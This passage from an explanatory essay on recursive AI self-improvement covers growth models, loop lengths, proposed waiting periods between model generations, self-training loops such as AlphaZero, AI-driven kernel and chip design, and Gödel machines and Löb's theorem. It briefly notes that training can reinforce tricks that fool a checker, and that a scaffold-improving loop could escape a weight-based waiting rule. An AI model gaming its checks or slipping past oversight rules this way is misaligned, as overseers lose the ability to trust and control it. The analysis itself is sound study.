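Ord illustrates this with two extreme cases. Both start at a capability of 1, with a first loop of one month. In the first case, the nth loop takes 1/n months and multiplies capability by 2 to the power of its current level. After four loops, or just over two months, capability is a number with 620 digits, yet the growth isn't singular, because the loop times, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, have no finite total. In the second case, the nth loop takes 1/n^1.01 months and adds only 1/n to capability. Capability is about 517 after 100 months, then passes every finite level before month 101.

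Singular growth can evidently be much slower than non-singular growth at every level that matters in practice. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects real capability to reach infinity, and he treats these models as descriptions of part of the path. The more important practical result is that a minimum step length widens the conditions for faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity. Such growth then occurs whenever the percentage gain per step keeps rising without limit, rather than only in a narrow range of cases.

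### A loop that gets 10% shorter

If the first loop takes six months and each later loop takes 10% less time than the one before, the loops take 6, 5.4, 4.86 months and so on. These times add up to 6 / 0.1, or 60 months, so infinitely many loops fit into five years.

If no loop can take less than a month, the shortening ends with the 18th loop, which takes almost exactly one month and finishes in month 51. The laboratory then completes one loop a month, for a total of 27 by month 60.

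The table starts from a score of 100 and compares gaps of 10% with gaps of 10 points.

| Length of each loop | Score after 60 months, at 10% a loop | Time to reach 10,000, at 10% a loop | Time to reach 10,000, at 10 points a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always six months | 259 | 24.5 years | 495 years |
| 10% shorter each time, with a floor of one month | 1,311 | 6.8 years | 85 years |
| 10% shorter each time, with no floor | beyond any finite level | just under 5 years | just under 5 years |

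If loops can keep getting shorter, the size of the gaps makes almost no difference to the date, because nearly all the loops happen in the last few months. If loops have a minimum length, the size of the gaps can change the result from 7 years to 85.

### Why doubling time is a different measure

Forecasters more often report a doubling time, which is how long capability takes to double. It depends on both how long a loop takes and how much the loop improves capability. A loop that takes one second and doubles capability has the same doubling time as one that takes two seconds and quadruples it.

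A falling doubling time doesn't show that loops are getting shorter. Suppose every loop takes six months and successive loops multiply capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256. These are one, two, four and eight doublings, so the doubling time falls from six months to three months, then to about six weeks, then to about three weeks. If the pattern continues, the doubling time approaches zero, but capability can't become infinite in a finite time because each loop still takes six months.

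Doubling times also depend on the scale used to score the systems, whereas generation time is measured in months whichever scale is used. Generation time is harder to define when improvements arrive continuously, and Ord acknowledges that some loops have no distinct generations. He still suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

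Neither measure can be used to tell in advance whether growth will be singular, because both of the theorem's conditions concern what happens after infinitely many loops. Ord gives the example of monthly growth rates of 10%, then 20%, then 30%. If that pattern continued, growth would keep accelerating, but capability would be finite in every month. Someone who assumed that all faster-than-exponential growth was singular would wrongly forecast an infinity in this case.

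### How short can a loop get?

An agent can redesign its own scaffold in seconds, but a better pretraining method takes months to produce a better model. A successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest features on today's chips, might take decades. Ord expects the shortest loops to run out of improvements soonest, because each changes only a small part of what makes a system good at AI research. He thinks an agent that keeps rewriting its scaffold while its weights stay fixed may improve for a while but is very unlikely to keep improving for long. Scaffold loops might therefore meet the theorem's condition on generation time but probably fail its condition on intelligence gaps. Loops that retrain the model have more room to improve it, but they take longer.

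Ord considers it highly unlikely that any useful loop can become arbitrarily short. If loops reach a minimum length while each still improves capability by a fixed percentage, he expects four phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at human speed.
2. AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall towards machine speed, and growth is faster than exponential.
3. Generation times reach their floor, and growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
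4. Capability nears a ceiling and levels off.

If each loop improves capability by 10%, capability grows by 21% a year when loops take six months and more than triples each year when they take one month. The second phase is the transition from one rate to the other. Capability could level off well below the best possible intelligence. Ord points out that even the best neural network might be far inferior to some other kind of algorithm, and that training data may lack information some skills require. He also warns that none of this makes the process safe. Even if AI only made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, a laboratory would make a decade of progress every year.

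Training time is the most obvious limit on how quickly one generation can follow another. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider a loop in which only the software improves and the stock of chips is fixed. Training takes months, which would delay each new generation. Eth and Davidson answer that a laboratory can use part of its efficiency gains to shorten training. If a run takes two months and better algorithms make training 30 times as efficient, the laboratory can cut the run to 20 days and use the remaining factor of ten to train a larger system. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent one.

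Efficiency gains used to shorten training runs can't also be used to make the next system more capable. Davidson estimates the resulting slowdown in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he labels a rough research note. His median assumption is that software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. If each new system also needs training from scratch, a sixth doubling is needed to halve the length of the training run, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. The slowdown is greatest in the most explosive scenarios. In an extreme case where one doubling would have been enough, retraining makes two necessary.

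Retraining causes a longer delay in Davidson's spreadsheet model than the 20% in the other calculation, because the spreadsheet starts with long training runs, whereas the other calculation assumes that laboratories have already been shortening them. The spreadsheet starts when AI takes over all the research, just after a 100-day training run. Capability then becomes infinite after about 5 months if improvements take effect immediately, and after about 16 months if they require retraining. If the spreadsheet starts after a 30-day run instead, retraining roughly doubles the time.

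The 16-month figure depends on continuous retraining, in which each day's training immediately makes the AI workforce slightly more productive. If a successor had to finish training before it could help, and training had some minimum length, Ord's theorem would rule out the infinity. So the spreadsheet is better evidence of how much retraining slows the early stages than of where the process ends.

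Laboratories also have some choice over how long a training run takes. Eth and Davidson expect them to choose shorter runs if progress becomes so fast that a model is out of date soon after it is finished. People could also choose to make each generation take longer.

### Making each generation wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a legally required waiting period to prevent recursive self-improvement without human intervention or understanding. A laboratory could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones for the first 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could make the wait much longer. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself as an experiment.

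During such a wait, the laboratory continues its research with the newest model it may use, so the pace of progress depends on how capable its models were some time ago. Ord shows that growth with a fixed delay of this kind can be faster than exponential but never reaches infinity in a finite time.

The delay slows progress by a larger factor when progress is fast. Suppose progress is proportional to the capability of the newest usable model, and capability would double every six months without a delay. A two-month delay stretches the doubling time to about 7.3 months. The same delay would stretch a doubling time of one month to two months, and a doubling time of one week to about four weeks. Amodei's comparison with the control rod of a nuclear reactor fits this pattern.

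If a waiting rule applied only to large jumps in capability, a laboratory could avoid it by taking many small steps. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026), a LessWrong post by annawang, suggests comparing each new version with the last model that completed its wait, so that small steps add up. The wait would begin when the developer gave an auditor a digital fingerprint of the model's exact weights. Training could continue during the wait, partly because banning it would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing. Since the fingerprint covers only the weights, a loop that improved the scaffold around an approved model would escape the rule.

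These waits are expected to have modest effects. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Eli Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and applying to every improved model, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

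Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are this short because researchers would keep using an AI model only slightly behind the newest. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days inadequate. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude remain. Six waits would then total only 84 days, even if all research stopped during each, whereas Amodei had written of gaining "even an extra year or two". Lifland's figures and those of Gould and Bostock come from the same group's modelling, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is large.

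Anthropic has also delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks, while its other research continues. According to Lifland, the AI Futures Project's median estimate is that this postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though the group considers that figure slightly too low. The delay lengthens only one generation, whereas even a 14-day wait, if Anthropic keeps to it, applies to every model that advances the frontier.

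## How can a system build something more capable than itself?

Shorter loops bring an intelligence explosion nearer only if each loop ends with a better system than the one that began it. People can already build machines that outperform them at a task, despite an old intuition that a machine has only the abilities its maker put into it. Deep Blue's programmers could not have beaten the world chess champion themselves, but their computer did in 1997. They knew how to make it search through possible moves, and it could search far more of them than any person. A maker can therefore lack an ability as long as it has a method that produces it. It is less obvious that a machine could find such methods and pass on more ability than it received.

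### Makers and what they make

In lectures in the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann proposed that machines above some threshold of complexity can build machines as complicated as themselves, or more so, while those below it can build only simpler ones. Factories are usually more complicated than their products, and if a machine has to contain both the plan of its product and the equipment for carrying out the plan, each generation would seem to have to be simpler than the last. But living things reproduce without getting simpler, and over long periods some have become more complicated.

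His design has a constructor, which builds whatever a coded description specifies, and a copier, which duplicates a description without interpreting it. A controller runs the two in turn. Given a description of all three parts, the machine builds a second constructor, copier and controller, then copies the description and puts the copy inside the new machine. The offspring is as complicated as the parent. If the description also specifies another device, the parent builds that too, and the offspring inherits the description of it. The constructor only has to follow the description, so the parent's complexity doesn't limit what can be described, but someone or something has to come up with a better description.

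In living things, better plans came from random changes and selection among the results. This process, evolution, has no intelligence, yet it produced ours. Chalmers uses this to argue that human-level AI is possible, but gives the argument a secondary role, partly because of an objection from his commentators Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. Intelligence might evolve on very few planets, and anyone who asks about it must live on one of them, so our existence is weak evidence that the process is easy to repeat. Octopuses evolved intelligence separately, which is some evidence that it is easy. But even one lucky case is enough to show that a process can produce something more intelligent than itself.

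Another commentator, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander, argued that we would need complete knowledge of ourselves to design something more intelligent than a person. Chalmers replies that we do not need this knowledge, because artificial evolution and machine learning can reach intelligence by a route quite different from the human one. In his 2010 paper, he instead considers whether a method of creating intelligence is extendible, meaning that people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Having children creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because nobody knows how to improve the process to produce geniuses. Training a neural network is extendible, since a laboratory can add data or computing power, adjust the algorithm and train again.

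The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord tried to prove the intuition mathematically. Computability theory classes machines by the problems they could solve with unlimited time and memory. Every ordinary computer belongs to the class of Turing machines. A machine of a higher class could solve problems that no Turing machine can, such as deciding for every possible program whether it will ever stop. According to Chalmers, Bringsjord argues that a Turing machine can never create a machine of the higher class, so ordinary AI can never lead to AI++. Bringsjord adds that people already belong to the higher class and AI does not, so AI can't even reach human level.

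Chalmers's main reply is that machines of the same class can differ greatly in intelligence. If people are Turing machines, then so are mice and apes, and a single class includes everything from a mouse to Einstein. Bringsjord gives no reason to think that any human is near the top of that class. Chalmers also points out that the theorem covers only machines that work with their own resources and with digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains processes that no Turing machine can reproduce, an AI that could manipulate them might assemble a machine of the higher class. He sees little reason to believe that people are already in that higher class. If they are, natural processes must make it possible, and engineers might use the same processes in an AI.

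The first reply alone defeats the main argument. A weak chess program and a superhuman one can run on the same laptop, and they belong to the same class in computability theory. Knowing what two machines could solve in unlimited time is therefore very little help in judging which is the better engineer.

A newer form of the intuition concerns training data. Genewein and colleagues describe an "abstraction barrier", the possibility that systems trained mainly on human concepts may be unable to form new ones. They imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with scientific knowledge only from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity. The comparison is a little unfair, because people didn't get there from seventeenth-century books alone either, but needed more than two centuries of measurement and argument.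 Genewein and colleagues themselves suggest that learning through interaction may be needed to get past the barrier. To exceed its training data, a system needs some other way to find out when it is wrong.

### Search, check and retrain

Checking an answer is often much easier than producing it. A sudoku may take an hour to solve and a minute to check. A programmer who can't think how to make a program faster can still time a proposed replacement and compare its output with the original's. A system can use this difference to improve on itself:

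1. It makes many attempts at a problem.
2. A checker throws out the attempts that fail.
3. Training adjusts the system's weights so that it gives answers like the surviving ones more readily.
4. The new system starts the next search from this higher level.

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem on 2% of its attempts. In 200 attempts, it has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. If training on the successes raises the rate to 20%, the successor often solves on its first try what its predecessor needed many tries to solve, and 200 attempts are now enough to solve problems that were previously out of reach. The original model doesn't need to have this extra ability, because it comes from the computing time spent on the search and from the checker's information about which attempts succeeded.

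AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, is the classic case. It learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, starting from random play. Its neural network gives each legal move in a position a probability and estimates who will win. A search uses these outputs to decide which lines of play to explore, and spends more time on moves that turn out well. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the search finds that it leads to a strong position and spends 60% of its visits there. The 60% is a better guide than the 10%. AlphaZero chooses its moves from these visit counts until the game ends and the rules determine the winner. Training then adjusts the network so that the probability it gives the move is closer to 60%, and so that its estimates better predict who won. The next search spends less time on bad moves, and the loop repeats.

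DeepMind's figures for AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, show how much search contributes. The network rated 3,055 Elo when it chose moves without searching and 5,185 when it guided a search. That 2,130-point lead corresponds to odds of more than 200,000 to one in favor of the version that searches. In effect, the network had a far stronger player to learn from, which was the same network with extra computing time to search.

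People designed AlphaZero's architecture and learning algorithm, and these stayed the same throughout training. Each network helped train the next only by guiding the search better. The final version was a superhuman player, but it could not design a learning algorithm.

Language models can use the same loop wherever a computer can check the answer. *What Improves, Who Drives It* describes an early method called STaR, in which the model writes out its reasoning for many problems, a filter keeps the good attempts, and the model trains on those before trying again. Reinforcement learning also uses the failures. In a common version called group relative policy optimization, the model attempts one problem several times, and each attempt's reward depends on how it compares with the others. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25. Before any rescaling, each success then counts as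 0.75 above average and each failure as 0.25 below, and training makes answers like the successes more likely and answers like the failures less likely. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, there is no difference to learn from, so the model needs a steady supply of problems that it can solve only some of the time.

Microsoft AI (2026) sustained reinforcement learning over thousands of steps for its model MAI-Thinking-1, partly through self-distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of another version of itself. The model scored 97.0% on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 94.5% on the 2026 edition. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, an outsider quoted by Willison (2025), suggested that much of the point of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was to produce training data for its successor. Whenever o1 reached a right answer after many wrong turns, developers could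 remove the wrong turns and train the next model on the rest. This process amounts to AlphaZero's loop applied to reasoning in words.

A system's results depend on how it searches as well as how long it searches. *JAXBench* (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on speeding up five low-level programs for Google's AI chips, with up to 144 attempts at each. When the attempts were independent, the model produced a working program in only one of the five cases. The average speed-up over Google's standard compiler was 1.07 times, counting failures as no speed-up. When the same model could revise its earlier attempts using feedback, it succeeded in four cases and the average rose to 2.43 times. With more context in the prompt as well, it succeeded in all five and averaged 3.82 times.

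### When the check is unreliable

AlphaZero's checker, the rules of the game, never makes a mistake. Suppose instead that a checker passes every right answer and also 1% of wrong ones. If the model is right on 2% of attempts, then 10,000 attempts leave 200 right answers and 98 wrong ones, so a third of the new training examples are wrong. On harder problems, where the model is right once in a thousand attempts, 10,000 attempts leave 10 right answers and about 100 wrong ones. A checker that was good enough for one generation can therefore ruin the next one's training data, even if its error rate stays the same. In practice the error rate may well rise, because training strengthens whatever passes, including tricks that fool the checker.

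According to *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a model that corrects itself without outside evidence can fail to improve its answers or make them worse, but its answers can improve when errors are reliably identified. V-STaR, a later version of STaR, trains a checker on both the model's right and wrong solutions. That checker still depends on someone or something having judged those solutions accurately.

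To keep improving a system across the board, a laboratory needs plentiful, precise feedback on general intelligence, and that feedback has to work even on systems that surpass the people who designed the feedback. Genewein and colleagues call the difficulty of providing it the evaluation problem, and they think recursive self-improvement may stall or degenerate without such feedback. AI could help by writing evaluations and speeding up human judgement, but they regard the problem as unsolved.

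Anthropic gave Claude-based agents a closely related research problem, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Scores ran from 0% for the weak supervisor's own performance to 100% for the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached roughly 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 cumulative hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing. They devised and ran their own experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, which gave the agents a precise score to aim for. Their near-perfect result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, the setting that mattered to the laboratory.

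Training on correct answers can still harm a successor if the answers are all alike. Suppose 1% of a model's solutions use an unusual method that will matter later. If its successor trains on 100 of those solutions chosen at random, there is a 37% chance that none of them use the method. The successor may then never use it, and later searches couldn't build on it to discover its value. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that repeated, uncritical training on a model's own output leads to a plateau and even degeneration. They add that search can counter this because its results are better than what the model produces unaided. Human data and deliberately varied practice tasks can also help preserve rare methods.

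### Changing the code and the chips

Searching, checking and retraining can improve a given design, but a designer can also change the design itself. Genewein and colleagues distinguish three routes by which AI could help improve AI, and compare them to ways that human abilities grew. The first, which they liken to genetic evolution, is to change code and blueprints, including those of chips. The second is to produce better data, as human cultures do when they accumulate books and tools. The third is cooperation, in which agents specialise and share the work. AlphaZero used only the second route, since its design was fixed.

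The best-documented examples of the first route come from Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains, a programmer supplies instructions, some initial code and an evaluator, which is a program that scores candidates. AlphaEvolve writes prompts using earlier programs from its database, and language models respond with changes to the code. AlphaEvolve compiles and scores the results, and puts only the best correct programs back in the database. To keep one early success from crowding out everything else, it can evolve several separate populations, or keep the best program of each length or complexity. The language models themselves don't learn from this unless somebody later trains them on the results.

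Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system sped up a kernel used in training Gemini by 23%. A kernel is a low-level program that carries out one mathematical operation on a chip, in this case multiplying large matrices. The improvement cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The kernel had therefore taken up about 5% of the training time, which is the most that speeding it up could have saved. AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing power worldwide.

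AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so these gains went into the same kind of system that produced them. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to train a system to a given level falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a 1% saving equals a little over three days of ordinary progress. But they attribute most of the progress to many small changes that add up, and about 110 separate 1% savings would produce the full threefold improvement.

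Newer cases from OpenAI are larger, but mostly concern the cost of running a finished model. According to OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the kernels OpenAI uses to serve its models. This and Sol's wider work on kernels cut serving costs by 20%, enough to run a quarter more copies on the same budget. OpenAI also invested heavily in tools for checking that Sol's kernels were correct.

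A faster kernel computes the same function as the old one, so on its own it makes the successor cheaper but no more intelligent. It can still speed up research, because a laboratory can spend the savings on a larger training run, more experiments or more AI researchers working in parallel. But a faster kernel doesn't help anyone think of experiments worth running.

AI also helps design the chips it runs on. In 2025, AlphaEvolve proposed removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for multiplying matrices. After engineers verified that the circuit still worked correctly, Google included the change in a forthcoming version of its AI chip, the TPU. Google DeepMind gives no figure for the improvement. By 2026, Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to help design its next generation of TPUs, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist,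 described the work as "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies". The metaphor fits because a better chip gives the next model more computing power without changing what the model does with it.

The optimizer is the rule for adjusting a network's weights after each batch of training examples. For almost a decade, the standard choice for language models was AdamW. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes its first serious rival, Muon, which was invented by humans and reaches the same accuracy in about half as many steps. At a rate of threefold improvement a year, halving the cost of training is worth about seven and a half months of progress.

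AI agents have begun to improve on Muon, at least on a small scale. In *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), an agent ran more than 40 experiments on a language model with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and changed one thing at a time. Its best optimizer lowered perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next word, by about 5% compared with Muon and about 8% compared with AdamW. It needs as much extra memory as AdamW, which is twice as much as Muon. These results don't establish whether the gain would hold in a model thousands of times larger, and testing that would be expensive.

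A laboratory can use a better optimizer to make the successor cheaper or more capable. If training stops at the old level of accuracy, the laboratory gets a model as good as the old one for less money. If training continues with the original budget, the result is a better predictor of text, and probably a better programmer and researcher too, which could make it better at designing the next model. This benefit is indirect because the optimizer improves the model's abilities in general and wasn't chosen for its effect on research.

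Architecture offers more room for change. In an ordinary transformer, the attention mechanism compares every part of the input with every other part, so doubling the input's length quadruples the computation. With a family of designs called linear attention, the computation only doubles. In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (2025), a system called ASI-ARCH proposed, built and tested new linear attention designs, and produced 105 that its developers rate as state of the art. This shows that the system can carry out the whole cycle of architecture research by itself, but the number of designs is a poor measure of how much better a successor would be. A model that could handle much longer inputs might well be a better designer, because it could keep a whole research project in view, while one that handled the same inputs with less computation would only be more efficient.

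GPT-5.6 Sol improved its own "draft" model, which raised the efficiency of its text generation by more than 15%. OpenAI uses these small models to speed up its large ones. The draft model proposes several words at a time, and the large model checks them together, which is faster because here too checking takes less work than producing. Sol ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model's size and structure. It also supervised the training and stepped in when hardware failed or the training became unstable. Because the large model still accepts or rejects every proposal, these changes made Sol faster but no more capable.

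### Changing the data and the practice

Training data has the most direct connection to design ability, because a laboratory can train a model on the work of designing AI. OpenAI says that Sol could rewrite its kernels partly because OpenAI had trained it to write and improve kernels in two programming languages. Sol then used this practice in one part of AI design to improve the systems that later generations will run on. To establish a recursive gain in Sunehag's sense, OpenAI would also have to show that Sol needs less work than its predecessor to make a comparable further improvement.

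The model can also write the practice tasks. In a method called Absolute Zero, a model invents reasoning problems and checks its solutions by running code. In another, R-Zero, two copies of a model take turns training. One copy, the Challenger, writes problems that the other, the Solver, learns to solve. The Challenger can adjust as the Solver improves, which helps keep the problems from being too easy or too hard. The 2025 R-Zero paper reports that this raised the average score of a model with four billion parameters by about 6.5 points on mathematics benchmarks. A higher mathematics score means the successor is better at tasks, and perhaps at some parts of research, but it is not direct evidence that the successor is better at designing models.

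AlphaEvolve also helped improve DeepConsensus, a Google model that corrects DNA sequencing errors, reducing errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. The improved model still only corrects sequencing errors and cannot design anything.

A different example comes closer to one model building another. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that a researcher gave Sol a rather vague request, and Sol found the right settings, chose the chips, started post-training a smaller model, Luna, and checked that the run was working properly. Jason Liu of OpenAI later explained that most of the settings already existed from Sol's own post-training, and that Sol had adapted them to Luna, a job that would otherwise have taken two researchers perhaps two more weeks.

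OpenAI also tests its models on AI research tasks, such as debugging research systems, improving training recipes and improving another model. Sol scores 16.2 points higher than the previous flagship, GPT-5.5. Sol carried out the last stage of building Luna, which is weaker than Sol but still scores higher than GPT-5.5 on these tasks. Sol deserves only part of the credit, because people designed the recipe and Luna had already been through other training. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places both models below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

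### Dividing the work

Cooperation could also make a group of AI systems more capable than any of its members. Genewein and colleagues give the example of Einstein, who could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had to grow his own food. Specialisation frees resources, which a society can use to support more people and more kinds of specialist. The process becomes recursive only if each round of specialisation keeps freeing resources for the next. Simply adding agents to a project is a single step, and the benefit shrinks as they spend more of their time coordinating.

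So far, AI agents specialise only superficially. Most teams consist of copies of one general model with different instructions, and Genewein and colleagues think these teams usually gain from working in parallel rather than from real division of labour. Microsoft AI went a little further by training three specialists, one in science and mathematics, one in programming and tool use, and one in helpfulness and safety. These differ in their weights as well as their instructions. But Microsoft's researchers chose the specialities, and no surplus from the first three went into developing a fourth.

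The clearest division of labour at present is between agents, which carry out research tasks, and people, who direct them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of the company's coding agents' output, and that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Anthropic likewise finds that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but lags well behind them in choosing goals.

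The search, check and retrain loop helps explain this pattern. A computer can measure within minutes whether a kernel is faster. Judging a research direction may take months and many experiments, and even then nobody knows how the rejected directions would have turned out. A laboratory can therefore give a model thousands of attempts at writing a kernel, but only a few at running a research programme. Anthropic suggests that research taste may be another ability that AI systems lack for a time and then acquire. It also argues that AI could speed up progress a great deal without that taste, because most progress between major new ideas comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

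## Can a system prove that its redesigned self will be better?

A test of a new design covers only the cases somebody thought to try, whereas a proof can cover every case. A system that could prove a redesign was an improvement before adopting it would not need a checker that sometimes passes mistakes, or months of experiments to learn whether the change had helped. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that works this way. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

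### The parts of a Gödel machine

The machine runs on a computer with a limited lifetime, and its software has two parts. A problem solver deals with the outside world, and can be any existing learning algorithm, even a poor one. A proof searcher looks for proofs about the whole program, including itself. The machine's goal is to maximize a utility function, typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its lifetime.

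The proof searcher starts from axioms, which are statements it takes as true without proof. They describe:

- how each instruction changes the contents of the computer's memory
- what each operation costs and which inputs count as rewards
- how the environment may respond to the machine's outputs
- the rules of arithmetic and probability
- the machine's own software at the start
- the utility function.

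A program can contain a full description of itself. For example, programmers have long written short programs that print their own code. The machine builds proofs with a few fixed instructions, none of which can add an invalid step. One of these turns an observation of the machine's own memory into a theorem, so its proofs can also use those observations.

While it searches, the machine writes candidate rewrites of its own code. It runs a candidate only after proving what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

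utility of switching to the candidate at time t > utility of continuing to search at time t

The candidate can then overwrite any of the software, including the proof searcher and the axioms. It can replace the utility function too, but only if the machine has proved that the replacement is better according to the old utility function.

The machine only needs to prove which utility is higher, not calculate either one. For example, doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is almost certainly worth the moment it takes to change the code. Schmidhuber also imagines a machine with a 100-year life that spends 10 years building itself faster hardware. If reward is proportional to computation, this increases total reward when the new hardware is more than about 11% faster, because the machine has 90 years left to use it.

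### What Schmidhuber proved

Schmidhuber's optimality theorem applies if the axioms are consistent, meaning that they don't lead to a contradiction. Any rewrite the machine adopts is then globally optimal in the sense that starting it now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. This follows because the alternative to switching is to keep searching, and the utility of searching already includes any better rewrites the machine might find later.

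Suppose the present program would earn 100 if it never changed, and a candidate would earn 110. If continuing to search is worth 115, because something better will probably turn up, the target theorem is false for this candidate. A machine with true axioms therefore cannot prove it and will not adopt the candidate. The comparison also counts a rewrite's effect on later rewrites, so the machine could adopt a small improvement now because it leads to larger ones.

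The rule therefore favours recursive gains only when they increase total reward. Schmidhuber notes that if the best way to earn reward is to repeat one simple action for ever, the machine may delete its proof searcher and stop improving. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite, or that successive rewrites will bring larger gains. Given the original axioms and search method, it also compares each rewrite only with waiting, not with every possible program.

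The machine has to ignore any improvement it can't prove. Some true statements can't be proved from its axioms, and others have proofs that would take too long to find. The axioms can also be consistent but false. If they misdescribe the environment, the machine could prove that a harmful rewrite is beneficial and adopt it.

### Why no practical version exists

The initial proof searcher tries programs that write proofs. If the programming language has K instructions, a program of length n gets about 1/Kⁿ of the time, so longer programs get less. The search then takes at most a constant multiple of the time that any given program would need to find the proof.

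That constant can be enormous. For a program of 20 instructions in a language with 64 possible instructions, it is about 10³⁶. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would have to search for about 40 billion years for each step the program needs. The machine can speed up its search once it has proved that some change would help, but it has to find that first proof with the slow search.

Schmidhuber left open the practical question of which useful theorems to supply as extra axioms so that the machine would not have to derive them from scratch. According to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), developers of working systems no longer require proof and rely on statistical estimates instead. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, replaces proof with testing.

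### Why a system can't fully trust its equal

The most useful kind of proof about a successor often doesn't exist, so even a much faster search couldn't find it. If a system could predict everything a more intelligent successor would do, it would already be as intelligent as the successor. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) call this the Vingean principle in a paper introduced by MIRI's *New report* (2015). Deep Blue's programmers, for instance, couldn't predict its moves, but they knew how it chose them and had good reason to expect strong ones. A system must likewise find some general reason to trust its successor. If the successor acts only on what it has proved, the obvious reason would be that whatever it proves is true.

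Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found a problem with this reason, which they described in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). Their "tiling" agents approve the construction of agents very like themselves, which do the same in turn, and so form a repeating pattern. The problem comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a consistent set of axioms and rules strong enough to describe its own proofs, and let "T proves C" mean that a proof of the statement C exists in T. Löb's theorem is:

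If T proves "if T proves C, then C", then T proves C.

In other words, T can prove that its proofs of C are reliable only if it can prove C anyway. To see why, suppose that T proves "if T proves C, then C". Logicians can construct a sentence L equivalent to "if T proves L, then C".

1. If T proves L, then T also proves that it proves L, because checking a proof is mechanical. L and "T proves L" together imply C, so T proves C.
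2. T can carry out the reasoning in step 1. It therefore proves "if T proves L, then T proves C".
3. Combining this with the original supposition, T proves "if T proves L, then C".
4. That statement is equivalent to L, so T proves L. By step 1, T proves C.

The argument works for any C, including "0 = 1". If T proved that all its own proofs were reliable, it could therefore prove "0 = 1" and would be inconsistent after all. A successor with the same axioms and rules has the same proofs, so its parent can't prove that they are all reliable either.

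*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows what this means for a simple agent with a default action. A clever but untrusted component suggests alternatives, each with a proof that it is at least as good as the default, and a verifier checks the proof. If we believe the agent's axioms, we can see that it will never do worse than its default. The agent can't use our argument to approve a successor of the same design, because the argument assumes that whatever the successor proves is true. If that assumption were one of its axioms, Löb's theorem would let the agent prove that every action, however absurd, was at least as good as the successor's default.

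Gödel machines face the same obstacle and a second one. A Gödel machine can't prove that its own axioms are consistent, so it can't rule out that they are inconsistent and that, if it continued, it would "prove" some policy was worth adopting and happen to adopt the best one. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the machine can't prove that switching is strictly better than continuing. There seem to be exceptions when the machine can calculate the most reward that any alternative could earn. For example, if pressing a lever gives the maximum reward at every step, the machine can prove that a delay loses reward. Schmidhuber's theorem is still correct because it covers only rewrites that the machine has proved worthwhile, but there may be very few of these.

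### Weaker kinds of trust

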